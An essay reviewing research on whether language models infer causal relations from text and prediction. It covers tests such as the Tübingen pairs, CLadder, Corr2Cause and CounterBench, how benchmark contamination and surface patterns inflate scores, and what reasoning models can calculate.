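Some researchers hope to read causes directly from any model that predicts events well. Math and Lienhart (2026), in *Your autoregressive model already reveals the causal graph*, prove that reducing a model's prediction error lowers an upper limit on the error in the causal graph their method extracts from it. They tested the method on vehicle diagnostic logs, where each token is an event such as a fault, so an arrow between tokens represents one event causing another. The method's F₁ score was more than 20 points higher than the strongest alternative's. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) similarly finds that transformers trained to forecast a set of measurements reveal which earlier values cause later ones, if the data meet conditions that make it possible to identify the causes.

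Those conditions matter because the causal hierarchy theorem still applies when the tokens are events. If a hidden fault triggers two warnings one after the other, the first warning predicts the second without causing it. *Causal Local States* (2026) explains that methods for finding causes try to filter out correlations produced by hidden confounders because they aren't causal links, but a forecaster can use them, just as shorts can help predict ice cream sales.

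In *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*, Lade, Jasti and colleagues (2026) showed that their own apparent success at finding causes in this way did not hold up. They had trained a network to predict the next values of several changing quantities. Multiplying its input weights by its output weights appeared to show which quantities affected which. Adding interventional data to the training set seemed to help, with p-values below 0.00001 in all 12 settings they tried.

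Additional controls undermined the result. A plain linear model did as well as the network or better. On Lorenz-96, a simulated system whose true causal graph is known, the network scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while an established method for finding causes scored 0.99.

Most of the apparent benefit of interventions came from the larger size of the training set that included them. About 60% of the benefit disappeared in a comparison with an observational set of the same size. The interventions also replaced a variable with new random values at every step, whereas do(X = x) requires holding it constant. When the variable was held constant, the advantage over a standard statistical method was significant in only three of the 12 settings and averaged 0.002. With random values, a technique that predates deep learning gained at least as much from the interventions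 in the larger systems.

Their test on climate records shows how easily a benchmark can mislead. The list of true causal links originally included two between El Niño and an air pressure index that, in this data, is essentially the same signal with its sign reversed. Removing them moved one method from first to last out of six.

This result covers only one simple way of reading a network's weights. The network also forecast worse than standard methods, so a very good predictor might still contain causal information. The study shows that such information doesn't automatically appear in the weights. It also supports the approach of Butkus and Kriegeskorte, who knew the true SCMs and checked their reading by editing the network.

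### From generated text to web text

Butkus and Kriegeskorte provide a counterexample to the claim that learning to predict can never produce a causal model. Their text contained interventional data, so the result doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem. In the abstract of the full paper, they conclude that statistical prediction "may be sufficient" for internal causal models to emerge. That is a reasonable summary of their results on text they designed for the purpose, but Butkus lists as an open question whether the same thing happens with web text.

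Web text is harder to learn from. It rarely marks interventions so clearly, and writers use different names for the same thing. Each test SCM had about 3,000 data strings, whereas a rare drug might have only one trial report. Many of the counterfactuals people write are guesses, and some are wrong.

In other ways, web text is easier to learn from than generated text. A trial report gives the average result for hundreds of patients in one sentence, whereas Butkus and Kriegeskorte's model had to work it out from individual samples. Textbooks explain what a confounder is, and ordinary sentences often state causes outright. So neither success on generated text nor the failures of Xun's small models will necessarily carry over to models trained on web text.

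Researchers could narrow the gap by making generated text gradually more like web text. They could remove the DO token from some of the strings, give the same SCM several names, make a share of the solved counterfactuals wrong, or hide one of the four variables. If the error on the 1,000 test SCMs stayed low through all these changes, it would be much more plausible that a language model can learn a causal model from web text. If the error rose sharply after one of the changes, researchers would know what to look for in web text. Xun's results suggest starting with the hidden variable.

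## Whether causal answers go beyond what the training text states

If language models only repeat causal statements, they should fail when their training text does not state the answer. The first tests in which they seemed good at finding causes could not check this prediction, because the causes were well known.

### Naming the cause from two variable names

The best known of these tests comes from *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* by Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023). They used the Tübingen pairs, about a hundred pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, in which one affects the other. They gave language models the names of the two variables, without any measurements, and asked which was the cause. *Bridging Causal Discovery and Large Language Models* by Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) gives an example of such a prompt, which asks whether lung cancer is more likely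 to cause smoking or smoking to cause lung cancer. GPT-4 did better on the Tübingen pairs than existing statistical methods.

The task was harder for those methods because they receive the measurements but not the names of the variables. Measurements of two variables fit both causal directions equally well, since P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), so a method has to assume something about how causes work to choose between them. One common assumption is that the effect equals some function of the cause plus random noise that is independent of the cause. The method fits a curve in each direction and picks the direction in which the leftover noise is independent of the supposed cause.

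GPT-4's better score therefore shows that the names are more informative than the measurements, at least to anyone who has read about the things named. Zečević and colleagues object that high accuracy on these pairs does not show that a model can infer causes, especially if it has not seen the data. They add that there are only 108 pairs and that the researchers who compiled them do not guarantee that every answer is right. The possibility of wrong answers is a less serious problem, because they would normally lower a good model's score.

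Kıcıman and colleagues tested whether the models had seen the dataset itself. They supplied the first few columns of each row, including the row's number and the variable names, and asked for the rest. According to *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), a survey, GPT-4 recalled 61% of the remaining cells and a quarter of the rows without error. These figures suggest that GPT-4 had trained on the file, but they don't show how much this helped, so they don't support the survey's conclusion that memorisation has only a marginal influence on the models' reasoning. A model that had never seen the file could still have read elsewhere that it is colder on mountains.

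Removing the names rules out this kind of recall. In *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models*, Prasad, Obeid Guzman and colleagues (2026) replaced the events in two sequences, such as alarms from two machines, with random symbols. They compared the probability that a language model gave to the sequences in each order, and took the more probable order as the direction of causation. This worked better than standard methods on several datasets. But it uses the language model only to recognise patterns, and it still assumes that a cause followed by its effect is more probable than the reverse.

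### Old graphs and new ones

Amit Sharma, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, later co-wrote a more sceptical one. That paper, *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025), tested whether GPT-4 had memorised six causal graphs often used as benchmarks. Given only a dataset's name, GPT-4 listed every variable in three of the six. This is strong evidence of memorisation, because causal reasoning can't reveal which variables someone chose to include in a graph.

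When the prompt also listed the variables, GPT-4 drew every arrow correctly in the three smallest graphs, including the earthquake graph. In Zečević and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 had answered that it had no information about John or Mary, but the dataset's name was apparently enough for it to recall the graph.

Srivastava and colleagues then took four graphs from papers published after the models' training data ended. This time GPT-4 reproduced none of the arrows. They also tested a popular method that builds a graph by asking a language model about causes. Its F₁ score was 0.93 on Asia, an old benchmark graph, but 0.54 on a new Alzheimer's disease graph with 11 variables and 19 arrows.

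Familiarity probably explains much of this gap, but the new graph may also have been harder. The five experts who drew it disagreed substantially, and the final version kept the arrows that at least two of them agreed on. Drawing a graph also requires distinguishing direct causes from indirect ones. Wan and colleagues explain that if A affects C only through B, then "A causes C" is true but an arrow from A to C is wrong.

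A score of 0.54 is still far above zero, and GPT-4 showed no sign of having memorised the graph, so the correct arrows probably came from other text. That text may have stated each arrow separately, for example that the brain shrinks with age, or GPT-4 may have inferred the arrows from what it did state. Testing models on new graphs can't distinguish these possibilities, because most of those graphs include many facts that were already known.

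### How often the training text states the answer

Feng and colleagues searched for causal statements in the training text of OLMo and BLOOM, two models whose developers have published that text. The first version of their paper, *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (2024), reports that OLMo's text contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and the reverse 99 times. On average, true causal statements were 12 times as common as false ones.

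They then grouped causal relations by number of mentions. On questions about which of two things was the cause, groups with more mentions generally had higher F₁ scores, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.97. These correlations use group averages, so they don't show how much individual relations vary.

The parrot argument predicts this result, but the result is observational and has an obvious confounder. Text also contains a lot of indirect evidence for well-known causal relations, such as mentions of warnings on cigarette packets and of smokers who fell ill. A model that inferred causes from such evidence would also do best on the relations that people mention most.

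Feng and colleagues removed this confounder by inserting made-up causal relations between nonsense words, such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", into ordinary documents. They inserted each relation 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times, then fine-tuned OLMo on the documents (trained the finished model further on them). Its accuracy rose with the number of insertions, and its confidence fell when they added statements that reversed or denied the relation.

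So repetition itself helps a model learn a causal statement. The experiment does not show that models can't infer such a statement, because the documents contained no other information about a blaonge to infer it from.

Another part of the study suggests that models do more than repeat their training text. Whether one thing causes another can depend on the circumstances. Rain may cause flooding during a downpour in a city with poor drainage, for example, but not during a drizzle where the drains are good. For one set of common-sense relations, GPT-4o agreed that the first thing causes the second 87% of the time without further information, 96% when the prompt described favourable circumstances, and 35% when it described unfavourable ones. If the model had only repeated a stored sentence, its answers would not have changed with the circumstances. GPT-4o had written the descriptions itself,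 which may have made them easier for it, but Llama 3's rate of agreement also fell in unfavourable circumstances, from 66% to 10%.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci, 2025) tested whether models could tell if sentences from medical abstracts stated a direct cause, a possible cause, a correlation or none of these. The models did no better on sentences from their training text than on newer ones, and the researchers attribute this to a lack of structured causal representations. But the models that had trained on this text scored between 18% and 25%, no better than the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores can't show whether familiarity would have helped if they had been able to do the task.

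### Training text that leaves out the causes

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested whether Llama 2 could infer causal relations from fine-tuning text that never stated them. They invented 100 numbered events, linked them in a hidden causal graph, and generated several training sets of 40,000 short scenarios each. Some sets gave only the order of events in time, others only whether events happened in the same place, and others only counterfactuals. After fine-tuning the model on each set, they compared the probabilities it gave to sentences saying that one event caused another, that the second caused the first, or that there was no causal relation.

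In the first experiment, all the sentences about time mentioned the two events in the same order. The table shows how often the model picked the true cause afterwards, for each wording of the test.

| Training sentences like | Tested with "event7 causes event28" | Tested with "event28 is caused by event7" |
|---|---|---|
| "event7 preceded event28" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "event28 followed event7" | 0% | 100% |

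The two training sentences mean the same thing, and so do the two test sentences. The model had learned only which event to mention first. The pattern was the same when the test used non-causal wording such as "is related to", so even the 92.59% is not evidence of causal reasoning. The training text also would not have justified the answer, because an event that comes before another isn't necessarily its cause.

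Larger versions of Llama 2, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, made the same mistake. More varied text helped, as it had when Vashishtha and colleagues added reversed arrows to their chains. The model relied much less on position once just a tenth of the sentences used the other order.

Llama 2 may have learned in pretraining to treat the event mentioned first as the cause, which would be mildly useful there. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for 40 familiar causal relations. When cause and effect appeared close together, the cause came first 60.77% of the time.

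### What Llama 2 could and could not infer

With the order of mention randomised, the smallest Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) drew some of the right conclusions.

| What the training text says | What follows | Right answers | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X happened before Y | Y did not cause X | 76.85% | 50% |
| X and Y happened in different places | Neither caused the other | 84.5% | 33.3% |
| Without X, Y would not have happened | X caused Y | 28.7% | 33.3% |
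| Without X, Y would still have happened | X did not cause Y | 53.5% | 50% |

The model was fairly good at ruling causes out. The rule about places is only approximate, since a storm in one state can affect another through a chain of events, but it is a reasonable guide to direct causes. The text never stated these conclusions, so the model must have inferred them, apparently with rules it had learned in pretraining.

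The result for time needs some caution, because the model also made the post hoc error, treating the earlier event as the cause. Given a choice between "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", it chose the causal statement for 71.29% of pairs, although the text had said only that X came first. Larger models made this error more often. A model that treats X as the cause of Y will usually reject the claim that Y caused X, so the error could produce many of the right answers in the table's first row. The error can't explain the result for places, because that training set did not mention time.

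Joshi and colleagues reduced the error by adding explicit statements about which events did and did not cause each other. For pairs that those statements left out, the model then output "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". Joshi and colleagues describe this as fixing the fallacy. However, the text supported neither answer, and all of these pairs had a causal link in the hidden graph. The test did not offer the correct response, which was that the text did not determine the answer.

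The failure on counterfactuals matters most for the argument that text carries information from the upper levels of Pearl's ladder. One training scenario states, in effect, that event58 has only one cause and would not have happened without event84, which is very close to stating that event84 caused it. Yet neither the model nor its larger versions did better than chance at naming causes from such sentences. The larger versions improved only at ruling out a cause when the event would have happened anyway.

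A model trained on all three kinds of text identified the true cause for 63.88% of pairs. The sentences about time could have produced this apparent improvement through the post hoc error. The same model recognised only 47.5% of unrelated pairs, compared with 84.5% for the model trained only on text about places.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that language models may not infer much causal knowledge beyond what their training text states. That is fair for Llama 2, a 2023 model, and for events identified only by numbers, such as "event84". No background knowledge exists about such events, whereas knowledge about enzymes and painkillers can help a model connect one article with another.

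### Facts that no document states

Under other conditions, models do learn facts that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. City 50337 was Paris, but none of the statements said so, and no single distance could identify it. After training on about 5,000 statements for each of five hidden cities, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also answer questions about the cities' countries and food. Owain Evans, who had argued against Kirk and Krueger that models can learn about causes from text, co-wrote the paper.

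Another of their tasks is closer to causal learning. Each training document gave the output of an unnamed function for one input, for example 6 for an input of 19. After training, GPT-3.5 could often write down the rule (divide by three and round down) and work backwards from outputs to inputs. The researchers drew the inputs at random, so the documents are like experimental results, and the rule is like one equation in an SCM. However, the format showed which number was the input, and there were no confounders.

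The models also learned to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, a distinction that takes over a hundred tosses to make reliably. But they were much weaker at combining two things they had inferred, beating the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one learned function to the result of another. Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability to infer hidden facts as unreliable, particularly in smaller models and when the facts are complicated. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they tested both.

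These models probably succeeded where Llama 2 failed partly because the hidden fact helped them predict the training text. A model that infers that City 50337 is Paris can use that one fact to predict thousands of distances, much as a model that represents the weather can predict many summer habits. Representing causes helped less with Joshi's counterfactuals, because a model could predict them by memorising the answer for each pair of events. GPT-3.5 had also already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to match a new name to an old concept.

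Later studies found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments in which models fine-tuned to choose risky options then described themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training text to explain later examples. It also cites evidence that models absorb more from sources that other training text has shown to be reliable. If this holds for scientific writing, it would partly protect a model from causal claims that go beyond the evidence.

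A closer test of causal learning would be to fine-tune a model on many separate experimental results, such as those of individual patients in randomised trials, and then ask for an effect that none of the documents states. The City 50337 experiment shows that a model can combine evidence scattered across documents, but that evidence was about distances between cities, which don't change when somebody intervenes.

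### Why a passage in the prompt is easier to reason from

Suppose one article reports that a drug raises the level of an enzyme, and another reports that the enzyme breaks down a painkiller. If both articles are in the prompt, a model can compare them directly. In pretraining, they may appear millions of documents apart. Training on each article adjusts the model's parameters to predict that article better, and neither step rewards the model for working out what follows from the two together.

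The model therefore has to make the connection when asked the question. It must recall the enzyme from the drug's name, then recall from the enzyme what happens to the painkiller. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both steps inside the network before it writes a word. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives a similar example, a question about who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers immediately has to find the year without writing it down.

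*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. One set introduced made-up celebrities by giving the name first and then a description, such as the director of a certain film. When the test gave the description and asked for the name, the model was almost always right with the documents in its prompt but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, because it chose names that had followed a description in training.

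Another set used nonsense words in statements like "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Models fine-tuned on such pairs inferred what follows from them more often than chance, but models did much better with the statements in the prompt. The gap was smaller when each fact belonged to a larger body of connected facts. That is encouraging for pretraining, because facts about real drugs and enzymes come with many related ones.

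In *Connecting the Dots*, by contrast, fine-tuning worked better than putting examples in the prompt. The prompts held at most 200 examples, while fine-tuning used thousands, and GPT-3.5 had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The tasks also differed. Locating a city or estimating a coin's bias requires averaging many noisy records, which suits gradual training, but working out what the drug does to the painkiller requires combining two statements, which is easier when both are in the prompt. If this explains the results, a model might learn a treatment's average effect from thousands of case reports and still miss a conclusion that follows from only two sentences.

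Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to improve fine-tuning. They put the training documents in a prompt, had a language model write down what followed from them, and added these conclusions to the training text. Fine-tuning on the expanded text matched using the prompt alone, and in many cases did better. Because a model wrote the additions, this is no longer learning from human text alone. But the additions contained no new observations, only information that was already in the original text and that ordinary fine-tuning had failed to use.

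*Latent learning* (2025) compares the problem to experiments in which rats exploring a maze seemed to learn things that weren't useful to them at the time but could be later. It suggests that what a network learns gradually may stay tied to the task or format in which it first appeared. A separate memory that retrieves whole past experiences would let the network use them more flexibly. For a language model, that would mean retrieving the two articles and putting them in the prompt.

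A model can do something similar by writing out its reasoning. Once it has written that the drug raises the enzyme, it can use that sentence and only has to recall the next fact. Most of the studies described here did not allow this, so they show what models infer without written reasoning. They probably underestimate what a 2026 model can work out from the same knowledge when it reasons in writing.

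Silent reasoning can also improve with training. Evans describes a 2025 study by Ye and colleagues, who trained transformers from scratch on artificial facts. At first the transformers only memorised the facts, but later they learned to combine facts in ways that resembled their training examples, and eventually in less familiar ways.

Models often misread causes even when the text is in the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) tested models on passages from academic writing, and the best one had an average F₁ score of only 0.535. *METER* (2026) left out any question that models could answer without reading the passage. It found that irrelevant details misled models when they looked for causes, and that their answers to harder causal questions often departed from the passage. A model that gets the painkiller question wrong should therefore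 be tested again with both articles in the prompt. If it still fails, the problem is its reasoning rather than how training stored the facts.

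## Tests of formal causal reasoning

A model that gets the painkiller question wrong may not know the facts, or it may be unable to reason from them. Formal tests rule out the first explanation by putting everything the model needs in the prompt: a causal graph, some probabilities and a question. The hospital's table would make such a problem if the prompt also specified that severity was the only confounder. A high score is evidence that a model can do causal calculations, but not that it knows what causes what in the world.

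### A question from CLadder

The best-known formal test is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each question starts from a causal graph of yes-or-no variables and a query from one of the three levels of Pearl's ladder. A program called a causal engine computes the answer, and a template turns the problem into English. The published set has 10,112 questions, and anyone can use the program to generate more. Some questions tell everyday stories, some contradict common sense, and some replace the variable names with nonsense words such as "zory" and "gwet".

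*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) gives an example in which talent and effort both directly affect whether a student gets into an elite institution. Among the students who get in, talent and effort have a correlation of −0.66. The question is whether talent affects effort among these students.

The answer is no. The graph has an arrow from talent to admission and another from effort to admission, but none between talent and effort. The correlation appears only because the question leaves out rejected applicants. Suppose half of all applicants are talented and half are hard-working, the two traits are independent, and the institution admits anyone who has at least one of them. An admitted student who lacks talent must then be hard-working, and the correlation among admitted students is −0.5. Admission is a collider, a variable with arrows coming in from two others, and selecting people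 by a collider makes its causes correlate.

Other CLadder questions are more like the hospital's problem. A typical one gives the graph and the probability of an outcome with and without some treatment, then asks whether giving the treatment would make the outcome more likely.

### A question from Corr2Cause

Jin and colleagues also built Corr2Cause, in which the model must work out the graph itself from a list of correlations. A question in its style might describe a closed system of three variables, A, B and C, where A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The model must then decide whether A directly causes C.

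Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other, and no other variables are involved. It follows that A causes C. A and B would be correlated if the arrows ran in a chain from A through C to B, or from B through C to A, or if C caused both. The only graph left has arrows from A and B into C. Now suppose instead that A and B are correlated, but become independent once the value of C is known. Both chains fit, and so does the graph in which C causes both, so it no longer follows that A causes C.

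Calling the system "closed" rules out hidden common causes. The solution also assumes that no two effects cancel out exactly. Corr2Cause therefore tests inference from observational data under conditions that make such inference possible, but that an analyst with real hospital records can seldom assume.

### The results of 2023

GPT-4 answered 62% of CLadder's questions correctly in the original tests, where guessing would give about 50%. A prompt that led it through the solution step by step raised this to 70%. It did as well on questions with nonsense words (63%) as on those with everyday stories (62%), so it wasn't relying on remembered facts about the things named.

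The 17 language models that Jin and colleagues tested on Corr2Cause did little better than chance. Fine-tuning on solved examples raised scores a great deal, but the models failed again when the questions used different variable names or wording. They had learned much more about how the questions looked than about how to solve them.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Vamosi and Forkert ran two of these models, both from early 2025 and with about 32 billion parameters, on all of CLadder. They used a version of the prompt that had led GPT-4 through the steps, so the second row of the table is the fairer comparison. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

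| | All questions | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 62.0 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4, led through the steps | 70.4 | 83.4 | 67.5 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 78.0 | 90.7 | 77.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2 | 93.8 | 89.8 | 71.5 |

Qwen3 gained most on interventions and much less on counterfactuals. Vamosi and Forkert then had the two models criticise each other's answers whenever they disagreed. Overall accuracy rose to 87% for DeepSeek-R1 and 89% for Qwen3, and both reached about 80% on counterfactuals. The models could evidently fix many of their mistakes by reconsidering their answers. In an earlier study, three trained graduate students averaged 94.8% on a sample of 100 questions.

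Newer models have roughly caught up with the students. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores on 9,866 new questions generated with CLadder's own program. The study ran some models twice, with and without reasoning before answering. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2 from 76% to 92%, GPT-5.5 from 81% to 95%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 84% to 94%. Scores from different studies are only roughly comparable, since a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 71% on these questions. This doesn't affect the gains from reasoning, which compare each model with itself.

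Clarke and colleagues doubt, however, that any of these scores reflect causal reasoning.

### How a random forest passes the test

A random forest, an older kind of machine learning model that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, predicted 87% of CLadder's answers correctly without access to the causal graph. It used only surface features of each question, such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities in it, and whether it contained words like "increase" or "overall". GPT-5.6 Sol got fewer answers right without reasoning.

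The forest succeeds because CLadder's program leaves patterns in the questions. Most questions about the effect of an intervention can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". Some of these questions list seven probabilities, but the last five hardly matter. Questions that share an everyday story also tend to have effects in the same direction, so recognising the story may be enough to answer them.

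Questions about colliders are worse because the program sets their answers without using the graph or the numbers. The answer is always "no" when the question is whether one thing affects another, and always "yes" when the question is whether it does not. The question about talent and effort is one of these, so changing its correlation of −0.66 would not change the answer.

Comparing two probabilities is not causal reasoning, and it gives the wrong answer on the hospital's table. CLadder cannot have many problems like that, because the forest scored 97% on questions about the effect of an intervention.

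Clarke and colleagues then deleted parts of the questions. Removing both the background and the description of the graph lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. But deleting a single word could greatly change a model's accuracy on a question. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs, but almost never after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

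Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the models were trained on CLadder questions and learned their patterns. People have copied the questions into many public repositories, and another team noticed o4-mini producing text in CLadder's style without being asked to. To see how easy the patterns are to learn, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models that had probably seen little or none of CLadder. The models scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning, and all four scored above 80% after 2,000 questions and above 94% after 16,000. The smallest, with 3 billion parameters, improved about as fast as the largest, with 32 billion, which would be surprising if they were learning to reason.

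### Evidence that the models do more than match patterns

Clarke and colleagues argue convincingly that a high score on CLadder proves little. This does not show how the models get their answers, and some of the study's own figures count against exposure as the explanation. The table again gives percentages of correct answers.

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
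|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an intervention | 97 | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| Effect on those who got the treatment | 99 | 82 | 89 | 88 |
| Collider | 100 | 57 | 95 | 70 |
| Which method of comparison to use | 62 | 82 | 92 | 92 |
| Counterfactual with fixed rules | 49 | 70 | 94 | 93 |

The collider questions have the simplest pattern, so a model that had learned CLadder's patterns should get nearly all of them right, as the forest does. But GPT-5.6 Sol gets only 70% even when it reasons first, and GPT-5.2 gets 59%. GPT-5.5 does much better, but only when it reasons.

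By contrast, the forest does no better than a coin toss on counterfactuals with fixed rules. In these questions, which resemble Pearl's firing squad, chance plays no part and the answer follows from the rules in the prompt. None of the patterns the forest found can explain why two reasoning models score over 90%, though its features may miss subtler ones. The fine-tuned models probably learned something about these questions too, since a model that guessed on them could pass 94% overall only by being almost perfect on the rest. But working through the rules is the obvious way to answer correctly, and it would explain why GPT-5.5 gains 24 points when it is allowed to do so.

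The most useful pattern also doesn't require prior exposure to CLadder. OLMo-3.1-32B, one of the four models that had probably not been exposed to it, scored 97% before any fine-tuning on questions about the effects of interventions, which only required reading two numbers.

The deletions also have a milder interpretation. Someone who knows only that 70% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients recovered will sensibly guess that the treatment helps. If CLadder's answers usually agree with that kind of guess, deleting the graph will not lower accuracy much, even for a model that would have used it. A better experiment would change the graph so that the right answer reversed, and check whether the model's answer reversed too. Collider questions never needed the deleted probabilities, and everyday knowledge would help with some of the other questions.

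The test with "hard-working" probably used GPT-5.2 without reasoning. A nearly identical question in the same experiment had a starting accuracy of 8%, whereas GPT-5.2 gets 99% of questions of that type right when it reasons. The experiment is good evidence that the model's answers are fragile when it doesn't reason, but weaker evidence about its answers when it does.

The reasoning models probably do carry out many of these calculations, but CLadder is a poor way to show it. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping the program that generates such questions private, or at least reporting how well a simple trained model does on them. It would also help to include many problems where the raw comparison and the causal answer disagree, with the probabilities in random order.

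### Contradictory scores on CounterBench

CounterBench, first released in 2025, is a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions about things with invented names, which a model must answer by formal rules. Clarke and colleagues also gave these questions to seven OpenAI models, testing two of them both with and without reasoning. Every score fell between 48.6% and 52.2%, and guessing would give 50%. The random forest, which was trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' success on CLadder doesn't generalise.

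*The Illusion of What If* (August 2026) reports very different scores on CounterBench, with 83.6% for GPT-5.5 and between 76.7% and 85.7% for five models from other developers. Some of these percentages can't come from a single pass through 1,200 questions, so they may rest on a smaller sample. Even so, sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points in the same model's score.

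GPT-5.5 probably doesn't lack the ability, since it failed in only one of the two studies. CounterBench's answer key can't be wrong throughout, because the forest could predict it, as could the four open models after fine-tuning on CLadder raised their scores from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is a fault in how Clarke and colleagues prompted the untuned models or scored their replies, though the two teams may also have used different versions of the questions.

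The prompt asked for a one-word answer, which would handicap a model that has to answer at once. But GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% even when it could reason before answering. It is also suspicious that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored at chance, although they are about three years apart. If half the right answers were "yes", a model that gave the same reply to every question would score about 50%. Counting each model's replies would show whether that happened.

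The higher scores aren't evidence of reasoning either. A decision forest that can't read a causal graph scored 79.1%, within the range of the six leading models in *The Illusion of What If*. CounterBench must share some surface patterns with CLadder, and until somebody removes them, scores of 50% and 84% are both weak evidence about whether a model can reason about counterfactuals.

### Rewarded answers, copied reasoning and running code

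The highest-scoring reasoning models were all trained partly with reinforcement learning, so their scores can't show what a model learns from text alone. Jin and colleagues' 2023 tests included some models that had only been pretrained, such as LLaMA, but these were weak by 2026 standards, and none of the later studies tested a model that had only been pretrained.

The closest example is the distilled DeepSeek-R1 that Vamosi and Forkert used, a smaller Qwen2.5 model that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning written by the full DeepSeek-R1. This fine-tuning counts as passive learning because the smaller model only predicted text that it had not produced. It answered 78% of CLadder questions correctly, so a model can apparently learn to reason carefully by reading enough careful reasoning. However, the text was unusual, because people rarely write down their reasoning at such length or include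 their false starts. It also came from a model that had learned by trial and error, which may have been necessary to produce the text even if the smaller model could learn from it passively.

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) further trained a smaller model from the same distilled family, using reinforcement learning on generated causal problems. It reports that the benefits carried over to CLadder and three other tests. However, Clarke and colleagues point out that the study didn't check whether the model had learned to reason or had learned shortcuts.

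In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that rewarding right answers can't teach a model to distinguish association from intervention when both lead to the same answer. On problems without confounding, a model that only compares two probabilities always gets the right answer, and each reward reinforces that method. They make the same argument about next-token prediction and conclude that neither kind of training provides any information about interventions.

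The conclusion is too strong, because the two kinds of reasoning don't always lead to the same answer. They give different answers for the hospital's table, for example, and training on many similar problems would penalize a model for using the shortcut. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's model was trained only to predict tokens, but it had to get counterfactuals right to keep its error low, and it did. The argument is more useful as advice on which problems to include in the training set.

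Chang and Geng also measured how often models mistake an association for an effect. Across 1,360 scenarios from another test, CausalT5K, GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 17% of cases, GPT-4 Turbo in 12.5% and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%. When GPT-5.2 was told only that its answer was wrong, it corrected about a quarter of its mistakes. When it was given a criticism of its reasoning, for example that it had ignored a possible confounder, it corrected 78%. Some of these criticisms drew on the test's own materials and may have hinted at the answer. Still, the model could often apply the right principle once someone had pointed out the flaw in its reasoning.

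Vamosi and Forkert's models did all their arithmetic in words. A model that could run programs might instead write a few lines of code that define the SCM, replace the equation for the treatment with a constant and print the result, much as CLadder's causal engine does. A correct answer would then show that the model had translated the problem properly, but the computer would have done the calculation. If a model's answer is that 68% of the hospital's patients would recover if everyone got the drug, instead of 70%, it has probably made an arithmetic error, which code would prevent. If its answer is 58%, the rate among patients who actually got the drug, it has used the wrong formula, which code would not fix. CLadder's yes-or-no answers can't distinguish arithmetic errors from wrong formulas.

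### Problems that come without a graph

A language model could learn to quote the large literature on confounders and colliders without being able to apply it. If the calculations on CLadder are genuine, at least some models can apply it, even to made-up variables such as "zory" and "gwet". This is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that language models only repeat causal statements.

But in every CLadder question, somebody else has already decided which arrows exist. For the hospital, that decision is the difficult part.

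*The Illusion of What If* includes its own test, in which the model chooses which causes to consider. Its 220 open-ended questions come from sources such as the "What If?" series by the cartoonist behind xkcd, and another language model grades the answers. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6 out of 100. It scored 73 for the coherence of its causal steps on science and engineering questions but 57 on history and society, where there are fewer established mechanisms. The most common fault in the weaker answers of all six models was a missing step between a cause and its supposed effect. The differences between fields are more informative than the scores themselves, because the questions have no known right answers and the grader had instructions to choose the lower mark when in doubt.

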